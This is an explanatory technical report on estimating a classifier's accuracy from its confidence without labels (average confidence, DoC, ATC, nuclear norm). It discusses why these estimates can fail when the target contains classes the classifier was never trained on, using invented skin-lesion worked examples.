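# Predicting a classifier's accuracy from its confidence when the target's classes differ from the training classes

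## How is accuracy estimated from confidence, and what does "closed-set" mean?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes. Its accuracy is the fraction of inputs it sorts correctly, and measuring it requires labelled examples, which are inputs whose true class is known. Labels are often missing once a classifier is in use, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate accuracy on new data from the classifier's outputs alone. This task is called unsupervised accuracy estimation, label-free performance estimation or automatic model evaluation, among other names. Many methods start from confidence, the probability that the classifier assigns to its own answer.

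The labels can be missing simply because the truth arrives after a long delay or never. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, contrast such applications with a stock-price forecast, which anyone can check a day later. Medicine has many cases where the truth is late or never known. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, trained a classifier on HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images in seven classes, and applied it to seven collections from other institutions. HAM10000 is the source, the labelled data on which the developers built and validated the classifier. Each outside collection is a target, the data on which someone wants to know the accuracy. Li and colleagues could check their estimates because they had labels for their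 targets, but a clinic that adopts such a classifier has only the images.

### Confidence and calibration

A neural-network classifier with $k$ classes computes a score $z_j$, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{l=1}^{k} e^{z_l}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability, $c = \max_j p_j$, is the confidence. With seven classes, the confidence lies between 1/7, when all the probabilities are equal, and 1.

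Nothing in the softmax formula guarantees that predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. A classifier for which this does hold, at 0.8 and at every other level, is calibrated:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid c = s) = s \quad \text{for every confidence level } s$$

From here it is one step to an accuracy estimate. Accuracy is the probability of a correct prediction, averaged over all inputs. If that probability equals $s$ among the inputs with confidence $s$, the average is simply the mean confidence:

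$$\text{accuracy} = E\big[P(\text{correct} \mid c)\big] = E[c]$$

Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* that if a calibrated detector classifies a set of radar echoes with an average confidence of 0.9, about 90% of its answers should be right. Kivimäki and colleagues proved more generally that when a classifier is calibrated, its mean confidence on a sample is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy and converges on the true value as the sample grows.

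The calibration has to hold on the target. Calibration on the source does not ensure this, even under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label given an input stays the same. Suppose a classifier gives both sharp and blurred images a confidence of 0.8, but is right on 95% of the sharp ones and 65% of the blurred ones. If the source holds equal numbers of each, 80% of these predictions are right, so the classifier is calibrated at that confidence. If nine in ten of the target's images are blurred, only 68% are right, although the classifier's accuracy on each kind of image is the same as before. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) describes such failures under covariate shift as frequent.

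Many networks are miscalibrated before any shift occurs. Chuan Guo and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that miscalibration could worsen even as classification error fell. The simplest remedy they tested was temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a single number fitted on held-out labelled data. This raises or lowers the confidences but, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes, leaves accuracy unchanged because the classes keep the same ranking for each input.

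A common measure of the remaining mismatch is the expected calibration error. One sorts the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between the accuracy $A_m$ and the mean confidence $C_m$ in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions $|B_m|$ in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,|A_m - C_m|$$

Without the absolute-value signs, the same sum is the difference between accuracy and mean confidence. The error of the mean-confidence estimate therefore cannot exceed the calibration error, and it may be much smaller if overconfidence in some bins cancels underconfidence in others. So calibration is sufficient for the estimate to work, but not necessary.

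### Three estimators and ten images

Average confidence (AC) takes the identity above at face value. For $n_T$ target examples with confidences $c_i$,

$$\text{AC}_T = \frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{i=1}^{n_T} c_i$$

Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel introduced maximum softmax confidence as a baseline for detecting misclassified and unfamiliar inputs. Its average later became the usual baseline for estimating accuracy.

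Difference of confidences (DoC) starts from the measured source accuracy and subtracts the fall in average confidence from source to target:

$$\text{DoC} = \text{Acc}_S - (\text{AC}_S - \text{AC}_T)$$

Equivalently, the formula is the target's average confidence minus the overconfidence measured on the source, $\text{AC}_S - \text{Acc}_S$. It is exact when the classifier is equally overconfident on the source and the target. The method comes from *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* by Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021). They call this formula DoC-Feat and use "DoC" for a regression on the difference in average confidence between source and target, fitted on labelled, artificially shifted datasets. Later papers mostly use "DoC" for the plain formula, as does the rest of this report.

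For average thresholded confidence (ATC), Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, count confidences where the other methods average them. They choose a threshold $t$ so that the share of source validation examples above it equals the source accuracy, then report the share of target examples above the same threshold:

$$\frac{1}{n_S}\sum_{i=1}^{n_S} \mathbb{1}[c_i^S > t] = \text{Acc}_S, \qquad \text{ATC} = \frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{i=1}^{n_T} \mathbb{1}[c_i^T > t]$$

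Their equations give the error rate, the share of examples below the threshold, which is equivalent because accuracy is one minus the error rate. They also tried negative entropy as the score, which uses the whole probability vector, while confidence uses only the largest entry.

This invented example shows the arithmetic for the skin-lesion classifier, using ten labelled source images and ten target images. The estimators do not have access to the last column.

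| Source confidence | Correct? | Target confidence | Correct? (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | yes | 0.98 | yes |
| 0.98 | yes | 0.96 | yes |
| 0.97 | yes | 0.94 | yes |
| 0.95 | yes | 0.91 | no |
| 0.93 | yes | 0.85 | yes |
| 0.90 | no | 0.78 | yes |
| 0.86 | yes | 0.66 | yes |
| 0.80 | yes | 0.60 | no |
| 0.62 | yes | 0.52 | yes |
| 0.50 | no | 0.40 | no |

Source accuracy is 80% and average source confidence is 0.85, so the classifier is overconfident by five points. Average target confidence is 0.76, so the AC estimate is 76%. DoC subtracts the drop in average confidence from source accuracy, which gives 80 − (85 − 76) = 71%. For ATC, eight of the ten source images must lie above the threshold to match the source accuracy, and a threshold of 0.70 meets this condition. Six of the ten target images exceed 0.70, so the ATC estimate is 60%. The true target accuracy is 70%, so the errors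 are 6 percentage points for AC, 1 for DoC and 10 for ATC.

Ten images are too few to rank the methods by these errors. Kivimäki and colleagues treat each prediction of a calibrated classifier as a biased coin flip that comes up "correct" with probability equal to its confidence. The number of correct predictions then has variance $\sum_i c_i(1-c_i)$, which here gives a standard deviation of about 1.2 images, or 12 percentage points. Even with perfect calibration, the estimate would often be off by more than any of the three errors above. With 1,000 images in the same mix, the standard deviation falls to 1.2 points. ATC has another small-sample problem, because any threshold from 0.62 to just under 0.80 fits this source equally well, but the target estimate ranges from 50% to 70% depending on which is chosen.

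On the source, one wrong prediction (confidence 0.90) is above ATC's threshold and one right prediction (0.62) is below it, so the two errors cancel. Garg and colleagues explain that the estimate is correct on the target if the target also has as many wrong predictions above the threshold as right ones below it. Here there is one wrong prediction above (0.91) and there are two right ones below (0.66 and 0.52), so ATC's estimate is one image, or ten points, too low. ATC uses only whether each confidence is above or below the threshold. Squaring every confidence on the source and target and refitting the threshold would therefore leave its estimate unchanged, but AC's would drop.

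Li and colleagues group temperature scaling, DoC and ATC into one family. Each has a single adjustable number (the temperature, the overconfidence offset or the threshold), which the user sets so that the estimated accuracy on labelled source data matches the measured accuracy. Whether the estimate also matches the true accuracy on the target depends on whether the same number is still suitable there. Garg and colleagues proved that no estimator can work under every kind of shift.

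### Dispersity

AC, DoC and ATC use one number per image and ignore which class the classifier chose. If it labelled every image a mole with confidence 0.95, AC would be 95%. Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, therefore added dispersity, a measure of how evenly the predictions spread over the classes. They compute it as the entropy of the predicted-class counts, on the reasoning that a classifier facing unfamiliar data tends to crowd its predictions into a few classes. To capture confidence and dispersity together, they stack the softmax vectors of all $n$ target examples into an $n \times k$ matrix $P$ and take its nuclear norm $\|P\|_*$, the sum of its singular values, divided by the largest value it could have:

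$$\frac{\|P\|_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\cdot n}}$$

The normalised nuclear norm is a score that tends to rise with accuracy. For seven classes and more than seven images, it is 1 if every prediction is certain and the classes are predicted equally often, $1/\sqrt{7}$ (about 0.38) if every prediction is certain but the class is always the same, and 1/7 if every prediction gives all classes equal probability. Converting the score to an accuracy percentage requires a curve fitted to datasets whose accuracy is known.

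### How source and target classes can differ

Deng and colleagues call a setting closed-set when the target has the same $k$ classes as the source, a condition that many papers assume without stating. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) also assumes this setting. It treats inputs from unseen classes as a separate problem, out-of-distribution detection, which aims to find such inputs so that the classifier can abstain. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which still uses AC, DoC and ATC as baselines, writes the condition as $\mathcal{Y}_s = \mathcal{Y}_t$. It also assumes covariate shift, which *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes as a common assumption in the field. Most published tests of the estimators have used the same classes in source and target.

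"Closed-set" concerns only the list of classes. The class proportions can still change, and so can the images within a class. The next table gives invented percentages for the skin-lesion classifier at four clinics. HAM10000 has no class for invasive squamous cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer.

| Class | Source | Clinic A | Clinic B | Clinic C | Clinic D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | 70 | 40 | 75 | 60 | 65 |
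| Melanoma | 15 | 35 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Dermatofibroma | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| The other four known classes | 10 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Clinic A, perhaps a melanoma referral centre, is still a closed-set target, but its class proportions differ from the source's. If the images within each class look like the source's, the change is a label shift. A different camera would alter those images, so the change would no longer be label shift alone.

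Clinic B has no cases of dermatofibroma, so its label set differs from the training set's. This is a label-space shift, but it can also be treated as an extreme label shift in which one class's proportion has fallen to zero. The classifier can still predict dermatofibroma there, and will always be wrong when it does. If the absent classes are known, they can be ruled out in advance, and there is more than one way to do this. Suppose the classifier gives an image probabilities of 0.5 for dermatofibroma, 0.3 for mole and 0.2 for melanoma. With no classes ruled out, it predicts dermatofibroma with confidence 0.5. Guillory and colleagues take the maximum over the shared classes only, which gives mole at 0.3. Deng and colleagues apply a softmax to the logits of the shared classes only, which gives mole at 0.6. Both methods predict mole, but the confidence this image contributes to AC differs by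 30 percentage points.

Clinic C has an unseen class, squamous cell carcinoma, which makes up a share π = 10% of its images. The classifier gets all of these images wrong, because its softmax probabilities sum to one over the seven known classes and it cannot answer "none of these". An unseen class is also not a limiting case of label shift. The usual correction for label shift reweights source examples by the ratio of a class's target proportion to its source proportion. This ratio is zero for dermatofibroma at Clinic B, but it is undefined for squamous cell carcinoma because the source has no examples of it to reweight. Clinic D combines the changes at Clinics B and C.

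When the target contains a new variety of a known class, the correct label is still available to the classifier. For example, a clinic may see an unusual form of melanoma that the source lacked, but the classifier can still answer "melanoma". Garg and colleagues tested this kind of shift with BREEDS, a set of benchmarks that groups ImageNet's classes into broader ones and puts different members of each group in the source and the target.

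### Known-class and overall accuracy

Unseen classes also make "accuracy" ambiguous. Known-class accuracy counts only the target examples whose class is on the classifier's list. Overall accuracy counts all target examples and treats every unseen-class example as an error. Since the classifier is never right on the unseen share,

$$\text{overall accuracy} = (1-\pi)\times\text{known-class accuracy}$$

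Guillory and colleagues drop target examples whose classes are missing from the source before they compute anything, so they estimate known-class accuracy. A clinic that cannot tell which images to drop will usually care about overall accuracy. From here on, "accuracy" alone means overall accuracy.

The choice between overall and known-class accuracy can matter more than the choice of estimator. Suppose two of the ten target images in the worked example, the wrong predictions at 0.91 and 0.60, were squamous cell carcinomas. Overall accuracy is still 70%, but known-class accuracy is seven out of eight, or 87.5%. The AC, DoC and ATC estimates depend only on the confidences, so they stay at 76%, 71% and 60%. DoC's estimate is off by 1 point from overall accuracy and by 16.5 points from known-class accuracy.

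## What have the standard tests of these estimators covered?

Most published tests of these estimators use targets with no unseen classes, so known-class accuracy equals overall accuracy. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) call this closed-set setting standard in *MANO*. Deng and colleagues (2023, 2025) also assume it, as do Li and colleagues in the June 2026 paper that introduced FRAP, an estimator that also uses a second, more broadly trained model. Garg and colleagues do not use the term "closed-set", but they define source and target over the same list of $k$ classes, which rules out unseen classes but still allows a known class to be missing from the target.

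*Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) is a partial exception. Pham and colleagues trained an evaluator on the past performance of many models, then used it to predict the accuracy of new ones. They trained it on thousands of target sets of 10,000 examples each, and the image sets varied in background, style and which classes they included. Some sets may therefore lack classes the model knows, as Clinic B did. Across five image classifiers, the mean estimation error was 17.5 percentage points for ATC and 16.6 for DoC. These averages cover all the shifts together, so they don't show how much any missing classes contributed. The paper uses "unseen" to describe models, and it reports no test with unseen classes.

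### Corruptions, new collections and changes of style

Many of the tests use damaged copies of the source's own images. ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. ImageNet-C applies 19 kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, to ImageNet's validation photographs at five strengths, which makes 95 test sets. All 95 show the same photographs, 50 from each class, so the classes and their proportions are the same in every set. CIFAR-10-C repeats the procedure on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and Deng and colleagues made a similar version of CUB-200, which covers 200 kinds of bird. Their 2025 paper adds ImageNet-3D, where the damage depends on the geometry of the scene, such as fog or loss of focus that varies with distance.

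Corruptions are easy to produce in quantity but artificial, so researchers also test on natural shifts. Some of these tests use new images of the original classes. ImageNet-V2 has three versions, each collected with a different strategy, and CIFAR-10.1 is a similar remake of CIFAR-10. Garg and colleagues also used satellite images from later years and various regions, and product reviews by reviewers who do not appear in the training data.

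Other tests change the style of the images. ImageNet-Sketch consists of drawings, ImageNet-R of artistic renditions, and CUB-200-Paintings of birds in watercolours, cartoons and stamps. Xie and colleagues found that the same type of network was well calibrated on Office-Home but miscalibrated on PACS, although both collections mix styles. ObjectNet contains only photographs, but they differ from ordinary ones because Barbu, Mayo and colleagues randomised the background, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint.

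### New subpopulations are not unseen classes

*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020), introduced in the previous section, looks closest to a test with new classes. It groups the original classes into broader "superclasses" by visual similarity, takes an equal number of classes from each, and splits these at random between source and target. The classifier learns to name the superclass. The Living-17 benchmark has 17 superclasses, such as "ape" and "bear", with four original classes in each. Entity-13 has 13 broader ones, such as "mammal" and "appliance", with 20 in each.

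Their example is a classifier trained to recognize "dog" from poodles and terriers and then tested on Dalmatians, for which "dog" is still the right answer. If the same training photographs had been labeled "poodle" and "terrier", with no general class for dogs, a Dalmatian would belong to an unseen class and every possible answer would be wrong. The same test photograph can therefore show a new subpopulation of a known class or an unseen class, depending on the training labels. Accuracy on a new subpopulation can be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and the estimator has to predict it. When the class is unseen, accuracy is known to be zero, so the estimator instead has to predict the share of examples that belong to unseen classes.

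Santurkar and colleagues checked that people could still do the task. They showed annotators source images from two superclasses, in two unnamed groups, and asked them to assign target images to the groups. The annotators did only slightly worse on target images than on source images. Standard networks had to choose among all the superclasses, which is harder, and in most cases their accuracy fell by more than 30%.

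Garg and colleagues measured how well the estimators predict such losses. For each BREEDS benchmark, they built 99 target sets from the subpopulations used in training and 99 from new ones, with corrupted and re-collected images in both groups. Comparing the two groups therefore shows the effect of new subpopulations on top of that of the other shifts. The table gives some of their mean estimation errors, in percentage points, for a DenseNet after temperature scaling.

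| Target | AC | DoC | ATC, confidence | ATC, negative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 11.9 | 11.1 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 8.5 | 7.9 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet, re-collected or sketched | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Living-17, same subpopulations | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subpopulations | 26.1 | 25.7 | 14.5 | 11.4 |
| Non-living-26, same subpopulations | 16.1 | 15.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
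| Non-living-26, new subpopulations | 29.9 | 29.3 | 20.1 | 18.3 |

ATC has the smallest errors in every row, but on new subpopulations it is still off by 11 to 20 points, which is a lot for a test in which the classifier can always choose a correct class. On Living-17, the errors of all the methods more than double. Garg and colleagues name new subpopulations as the main remaining weakness.

### How researchers make the class lists match

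Two of the tests above would not be closed-set if researchers used them as they come. ImageNet-R covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so 800 are absent. ObjectNet has 313 categories, of which 113 also occur in ImageNet, according to both *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) and *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022). It therefore lacks nearly 900 of the classes that an ImageNet classifier can name and has 200 that the classifier cannot name, which is the combination found at Clinic D. (The descriptions of the ImageNet set-up in both papers by Deng and colleagues swap the two numbers, giving 113 shared classes for ImageNet-R and 200 for ObjectNet. A later passage in the 2025 paper has them the right way round.)

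Tests have handled absent classes in two ways. Garg and colleagues trained a separate classifier on only the 200 classes of ImageNet-R, so its classes matched the target's. Deng and colleagues kept the full classifier but used only the logits of the shared classes. The second method needs no retraining, but it raises the probabilities of the remaining classes, as in the Clinic B example, and can push an image above ATC's threshold. DoC and ATC compare the target with the source, so if the target confidences are computed over 113 classes, the source accuracy, average source confidence and threshold must be computed over the same 113, not the original 1,000.

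A closed-set test on ObjectNet requires removing the images in its 200 new categories, because selecting logits leaves them in the dataset. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* reports that 18,574 of the 50,000 images are in the 113 shared categories, which leaves 31,426 images, or 63%, to remove. If these images were kept and counted as errors, the unseen share π would be 0.63 and no ImageNet classifier could exceed an overall accuracy of 37%. A classifier with a known-class accuracy of 50% would have an overall accuracy of about 19%.

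The two steps require different knowledge. Selecting logits requires a list of the classes that occur in the target. A user may well have one, as when a factory knows which products are on the line this week. Removing the images of unseen classes requires knowing whether each image belongs to a class the classifier was trained on. Benchmark labels provide this information, but the estimators are meant to work without target labels. A user who selects logits but cannot remove the unseen-class images leaves them in the estimate, each with a confidence for a class it does not belong to.

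### The headline results

Garg and colleagues report that ATC reduces estimation error two- to fourfold compared with earlier methods. They compare it mainly with generalized disagreement equality (GDE), which trains the same network twice and estimates the error rate as the share of target examples on which the two copies disagree. Some individual results fall outside the two- to fourfold range. On the re-collected and sketched versions of ImageNet, ATC with negative entropy had an estimation error of 0.8 points against 6.2 for GDE, a nearly eightfold reduction. On corrupted ImageNet, it was 4.9 against 6.3. On RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells from different experimental batches, ATC's error of 4.5 points was barely better than the 4.8 of plain average confidence.

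In 2025, Deng and colleagues fitted a straight line for each classifier to predict its true accuracy on a test set from the estimator's score. They then computed R², the share of the variation in accuracy that the line accounts for. The average R² across CIFAR-10, CUB-200, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-3D was 0.863 for AC, 0.865 for DoC, 0.891 for ATC and 0.984 for the nuclear norm.

Much of the gap between ATC and the nuclear norm comes from a few classifiers. ATC's R² was only 0.409 for the ConvNeXt network on ImageNet-C and 0.461 for a ResNet-101 on CUB-200, but on ImageNet-3D it was above 0.97 for every classifier and averaged 0.985, against 0.975 for the nuclear norm. The ConvNeXt figure also looks unstable. The 2023 paper by Deng and colleagues reported 0.888 for ATC with the same architecture and benchmark, while both papers reported 0.967 for the nuclear norm. These results therefore support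 the nuclear norm's consistency across architectures better than they support the exact size of its lead.

All of these results are closed-set. Most of the test sets used for the R² averages also have equal class proportions, which suits the nuclear norm because its score depends partly on how evenly the predictions spread over the classes. Deng and colleagues tested unequal proportions separately, and the measures that use dispersity performed less well there.

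### Correlation and estimation error

R² cannot replace estimation error. In an invented example, two estimators predict a classifier's accuracy on five test sets. Estimator A is always 12 points too high, and estimator B alternates between 6 points too low and 6 points too high.

| Test set | True accuracy (%) | Estimator A (%) | Estimator B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 92 | 74 |
| 2 | 70 | 82 | 76 |
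| 3 | 60 | 72 | 54 |
| 4 | 50 | 62 | 56 |
| 5 | 40 | 52 | 34 |
| Mean estimation error (points) | | 12 | 6 |
| R² | | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Rank correlation | | 1.0 | 0.8 |

A has an R² of 1, although its errors are twice as large as B's. The fitted line has its own intercept and slope, so it corrects for A's estimates always being 12 points too high. An estimator whose overestimate grew linearly as accuracy fell would also have an R² of 1. Spearman's rank correlation, which Deng and colleagues also report, depends only on the order of the test sets, and A ranks them correctly. Deng and colleagues also rescale both axes with a probit transformation, which stretches the regions near 0 and 100%. This bends A's line a little, but its R² is still 0.99.

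There are two good reasons to use these measures. First, some scores are not estimates of accuracy. The nuclear norm is not a percentage, so it has no estimation error until someone converts it into an accuracy, and Xie and colleagues designed their score to correlate linearly with accuracy, not to equal it. Second, if the task is to pick the best of several models for one target, a bias that affects all of them equally doesn't change which one is picked. Deng and colleagues also tested this use. On the ImageNet targets, the average rank correlation between score and accuracy across models was 0.942 for ATC and 0.935 for the nuclear norm. On Camelyon17, where 45 models classified tissue images by whether they contained a tumour, it was 0.111 for ATC and 0.772 for the nuclear norm.

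To estimate one classifier's accuracy on one target, a user needs the line relating score to accuracy as well as the correlation. The line can be fitted on labelled, artificially shifted datasets. With enough of them, the user would find that A is 12 points too high and could subtract the difference. This works if the real target has the same bias as the datasets used for the fit. Garg and colleagues tried it with DoC on Living-17, fitting the line on shifted images of the training subpopulations and applying it to new subpopulations. The relation between score and accuracy changed with the subpopulations. The fitted line reduced the mean error from 24.4 points to 13.3, but ATC had an error of 10.2 points without one.

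Unseen classes could cause a bias of the same kind. Suppose 20% of the images in each of five targets belong to unseen classes, and an estimator exactly predicts the known-class accuracies of 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40%. The overall accuracies are then 64, 56, 48, 40 and 32%. The estimates are 8 to 16 points too high, or 12 on average, but R² and the rank correlation are both 1. Either measure could drop only if the unseen share differed between the targets.

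## When can unlabelled data determine accuracy at all?

Whether a classifier is right about an input depends on the input's true label, which unlabelled target data do not contain. For a classifier that gives input $x$ the label $f(x)$, target accuracy is

$$\text{Acc}_T = \int p_t(x)\,p_t\big(y=f(x)\mid x\big)\,dx$$

The target data reveal $p_t(x)$, the distribution of the inputs, but not $p_t(y\mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input. An estimator has to get the missing information from the source data, which requires an assumption about what the source and target share. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would leave only one possible value for it. If accuracy is not identifiable, neither a larger sample nor a better formula can determine it.

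### The impossibility result

Garg and colleagues assume that the complete source distribution, $p_s(x,y)$, and the complete distribution of target inputs, $p_t(x)$, are known. They show in Proposition 1 that an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy is identifiable if and only if these two distributions, together with the assumptions about the shift, determine $p_t(y\mid x)$ uniquely.

One direction of the proof is immediate, because a known $p_t(y\mid x)$ can go straight into the formula above. For the other direction, take two classes, 0 and 1, and suppose that two different label probabilities, $p$ and $p'$, are both compatible with everything the user knows. Now build a classifier to exploit the difference. Where $p$ makes class 1 more likely than $p'$ does, the classifier predicts 0. Where $p$ makes class 1 less likely, it predicts 1. Wherever the two differ, its answer is then less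 likely to be right under $p$ than under $p'$, so its accuracy is lower under $p$ by

$$\int p_t(x)\,\big|p(y=1\mid x)-p'(y=1\mid x)\big|\,dx > 0$$

The source data, the target inputs and the classifier's outputs are the same in both cases, so any estimator returns the same number in both. In at least one case, that number is wrong by at least half the difference between the two true accuracies.

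It follows (Corollary 1) that without assumptions about the classifier, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. A method that is right under one assumption will be wrong under another assumption that fits the same data.

Earlier work reached similar conclusions about learning. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied what a learner needs to assume if it has labelled source data and unlabelled target data. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) summarises their answer using three assumptions: covariate shift, similar input distributions, and the existence of a single classifier with low error on both source and target. Covariate shift combined with only one of the other two is not enough. The learner studied by Ben David, Lu and colleagues has finite samples and must find a good classifier. Garg and colleagues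 still need an assumption, even though they allow unlimited data and only want to estimate the accuracy of an existing classifier.

### One set of inputs, two accuracies

An invented example shows the problem with the two most common assumptions, label shift and covariate shift. The input is a single feature $x$, either 0 or 1. The two classes are equally common in the source, and $x$ is 1 for 90% of class 1 and 40% of class 0. The classifier predicts class 1 when $x=1$ and class 0 when $x=0$. It is right on 90% of class 1 and 60% of class 0, so its source accuracy is 75%.

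In the source, 65% of the inputs have $x=1$. In the unlabelled target, 80% do.

Under label shift, $x$ is still 1 for 90% of class 1 and 40% of class 0. If a share $q$ of the target belongs to class 1, then $0.9q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.8$, which gives $q = 0.8$. Accuracy is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 84\%$.

Under covariate shift, the label probabilities for each value of $x$ are the same in the target as in the source. In the source, 69.2% of the examples with $x=1$ belong to class 1 (0.45/0.65), and 85.7% of those with $x=0$ belong to class 0 (0.30/0.35). Accuracy on the target is therefore $0.8 \times 0.692 + 0.2 \times 0.857$, or about 72.5%.

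The table shows what each assumption implies for 1,000 target examples.

| Assumption | Input | Class 1 | Class 0 | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 800 with $x=1$ | 720 | 80 | 720 |
| Label shift | 200 with $x=0$ | 80 | 120 | 120 |
| Covariate shift | 800 with $x=1$ | 554 | 246 | 554 |
| Covariate shift | 200 with $x=0$ | 29 | 171 | 171 |

If the classifier is calibrated on the source, its confidence is 0.692 when $x=1$ and 0.857 when $x=0$. Average confidence on the target is 72.5% whichever assumption is true. DoC gives the same figure, because a calibrated classifier has no overconfidence to subtract. Both estimates are exact under covariate shift and 11.5 points too low under label shift. They carry the source's label probabilities over to the target, and covariate shift is the assumption that this is correct. (ATC has no exact answer here, since with only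 two confidence values no threshold leaves 75% of the source above it.)

The target inputs can sometimes rule out an assumption, but they cannot confirm one. Under label shift, between 40% and 90% of the target inputs must have $x=1$, so observing 95% would rule it out. Observing 80% would be consistent with label shift, covariate shift and many other labellings. Without any assumption, the accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%.

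Garg and colleagues make the same comparison with two overlapping bell curves, one for each class. The two assumptions can give a classifier the same error, although the paper states that the errors always differ. One of the two terms in its formula for the difference has the wrong sign, and with the sign corrected the terms can cancel. For example, a classifier that splits the inputs midway between the curves has the same accuracy under both assumptions if the classes are equally common in the source. The corollary still holds, because it needs only one classifier for which the accuracies differ. The exception also shows that the whole of $p_t(y\mid x)$ is needed in Proposition 1 because the proposition covers every possible classifier. Determining the accuracy of one particular classifier requires only the average probability of the labels it predicts.

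Moreo (2025) proved in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that, with two classes, a perfect accuracy estimator could be turned into a perfect estimator of class proportions or a perfect calibrator, and vice versa. For example, suppose such an estimator reported 90% accuracy on the 800 examples predicted as class 1 and 60% on the 200 predicted as class 0. Class 1 would then have 720 members in the first group and 80 in the second, since the 40% wrongly predicted as class 0 must belong to class 1. That inference would fail if the target contained an unseen class, because a wrongly classified example could belong to that class instead.

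### Assumptions that are enough

Accuracy is identifiable under covariate shift if every target input could also have occurred in the source, and under label shift if the classes have sufficiently distinct input distributions. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) uses a less restrictive assumption, which lets class proportions change by different amounts in different groups of people. The error rates for each class within each group come from the source, while the group sizes and the class proportions within each group come from the unlabelled target data. Together these determine the overall error.

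*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) studies sparse joint shift, in which the labels and a few features change together. For example, a model predicts which customers will leave a company. Two years later, departures have risen in some states and fallen in others, but among customers with the same state and outcome, the other features have the same distribution as before. Chen and colleagues proved that sparse joint shift is identifiable if the unchanged features differ enough between classes. Identifiability cannot be guaranteed if more than half of the features may shift. On real datasets with natural shifts, their method reduced estimation error by up to 66% compared with standard approaches.

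Without some such link, more unlabelled data do not help. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives an example in which a learner must choose which of two features to rely on in the target. The two candidate targets differ only in their labels, so unlabelled points cannot settle the choice. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, found the same obstacle for classifiers that return a list of plausible labels. They construct two targets with identical inputs, but a certain region of the inputs contains a given class in only one of them. A method without target labels must either miss the class in that target or list it needlessly in the other. They note that this does not rule out guarantees under covariate shift, label shift or other assumptions that connect source and target.

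### Two readings of one new cluster

The following extension to unseen classes is a derivation from the argument of Garg and colleagues, not a result they state or test.

Suppose 20% of a target's images form a cluster unlike anything in the source, and the skin-lesion classifier assigns all of them to melanoma. On the other 80%, its accuracy is 85%. The cluster could be an unusual form of melanoma, in which case all the predictions in it are right, or squamous cell carcinoma, a class the classifier does not have, in which case they are all wrong.

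| Reading of the cluster | Overall accuracy | Known-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual members of class B | 0.8 × 85 + 20 = 88% | 88% |
| An unseen class | 0.8 × 85 + 0 = 68% | 85% |

The images are the same on both readings, so the classifier's outputs are too. If mean confidence is 0.85 outside the cluster and 0.90 inside it, AC is 86% either way, which is 2 points too low on the first reading and 18 too high on the second. DoC, ATC, the nuclear norm and any other method that uses only the source data and the target images also give the same estimate on both readings. The true accuracies differ by 20 points, so every such method is at least 10 points off on one of them.

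In a third reading, the cluster consists of unusual moles. Overall accuracy is again 68%, but accuracy on the known classes is now also 68%. So even a user who learned that the classifier was wrong on the whole cluster could not tell whether the cluster was a new class.

The standard assumptions avoid this problem by excluding unseen classes. Covariate shift keeps the label probabilities for each input the same in the source and the target. An unseen class has zero probability for every source input, so it also has zero probability for any target input that could have occurred in the source. The assumption does not cover a cluster that lies outside the source's inputs, because the source has no label probabilities to carry over to it. Under label shift, the target is a mixture of the source's classes in new proportions, so it cannot contain a new class. Sparse joint shift relies on ratios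 of target to source probabilities, which are undefined for a class with no source examples.

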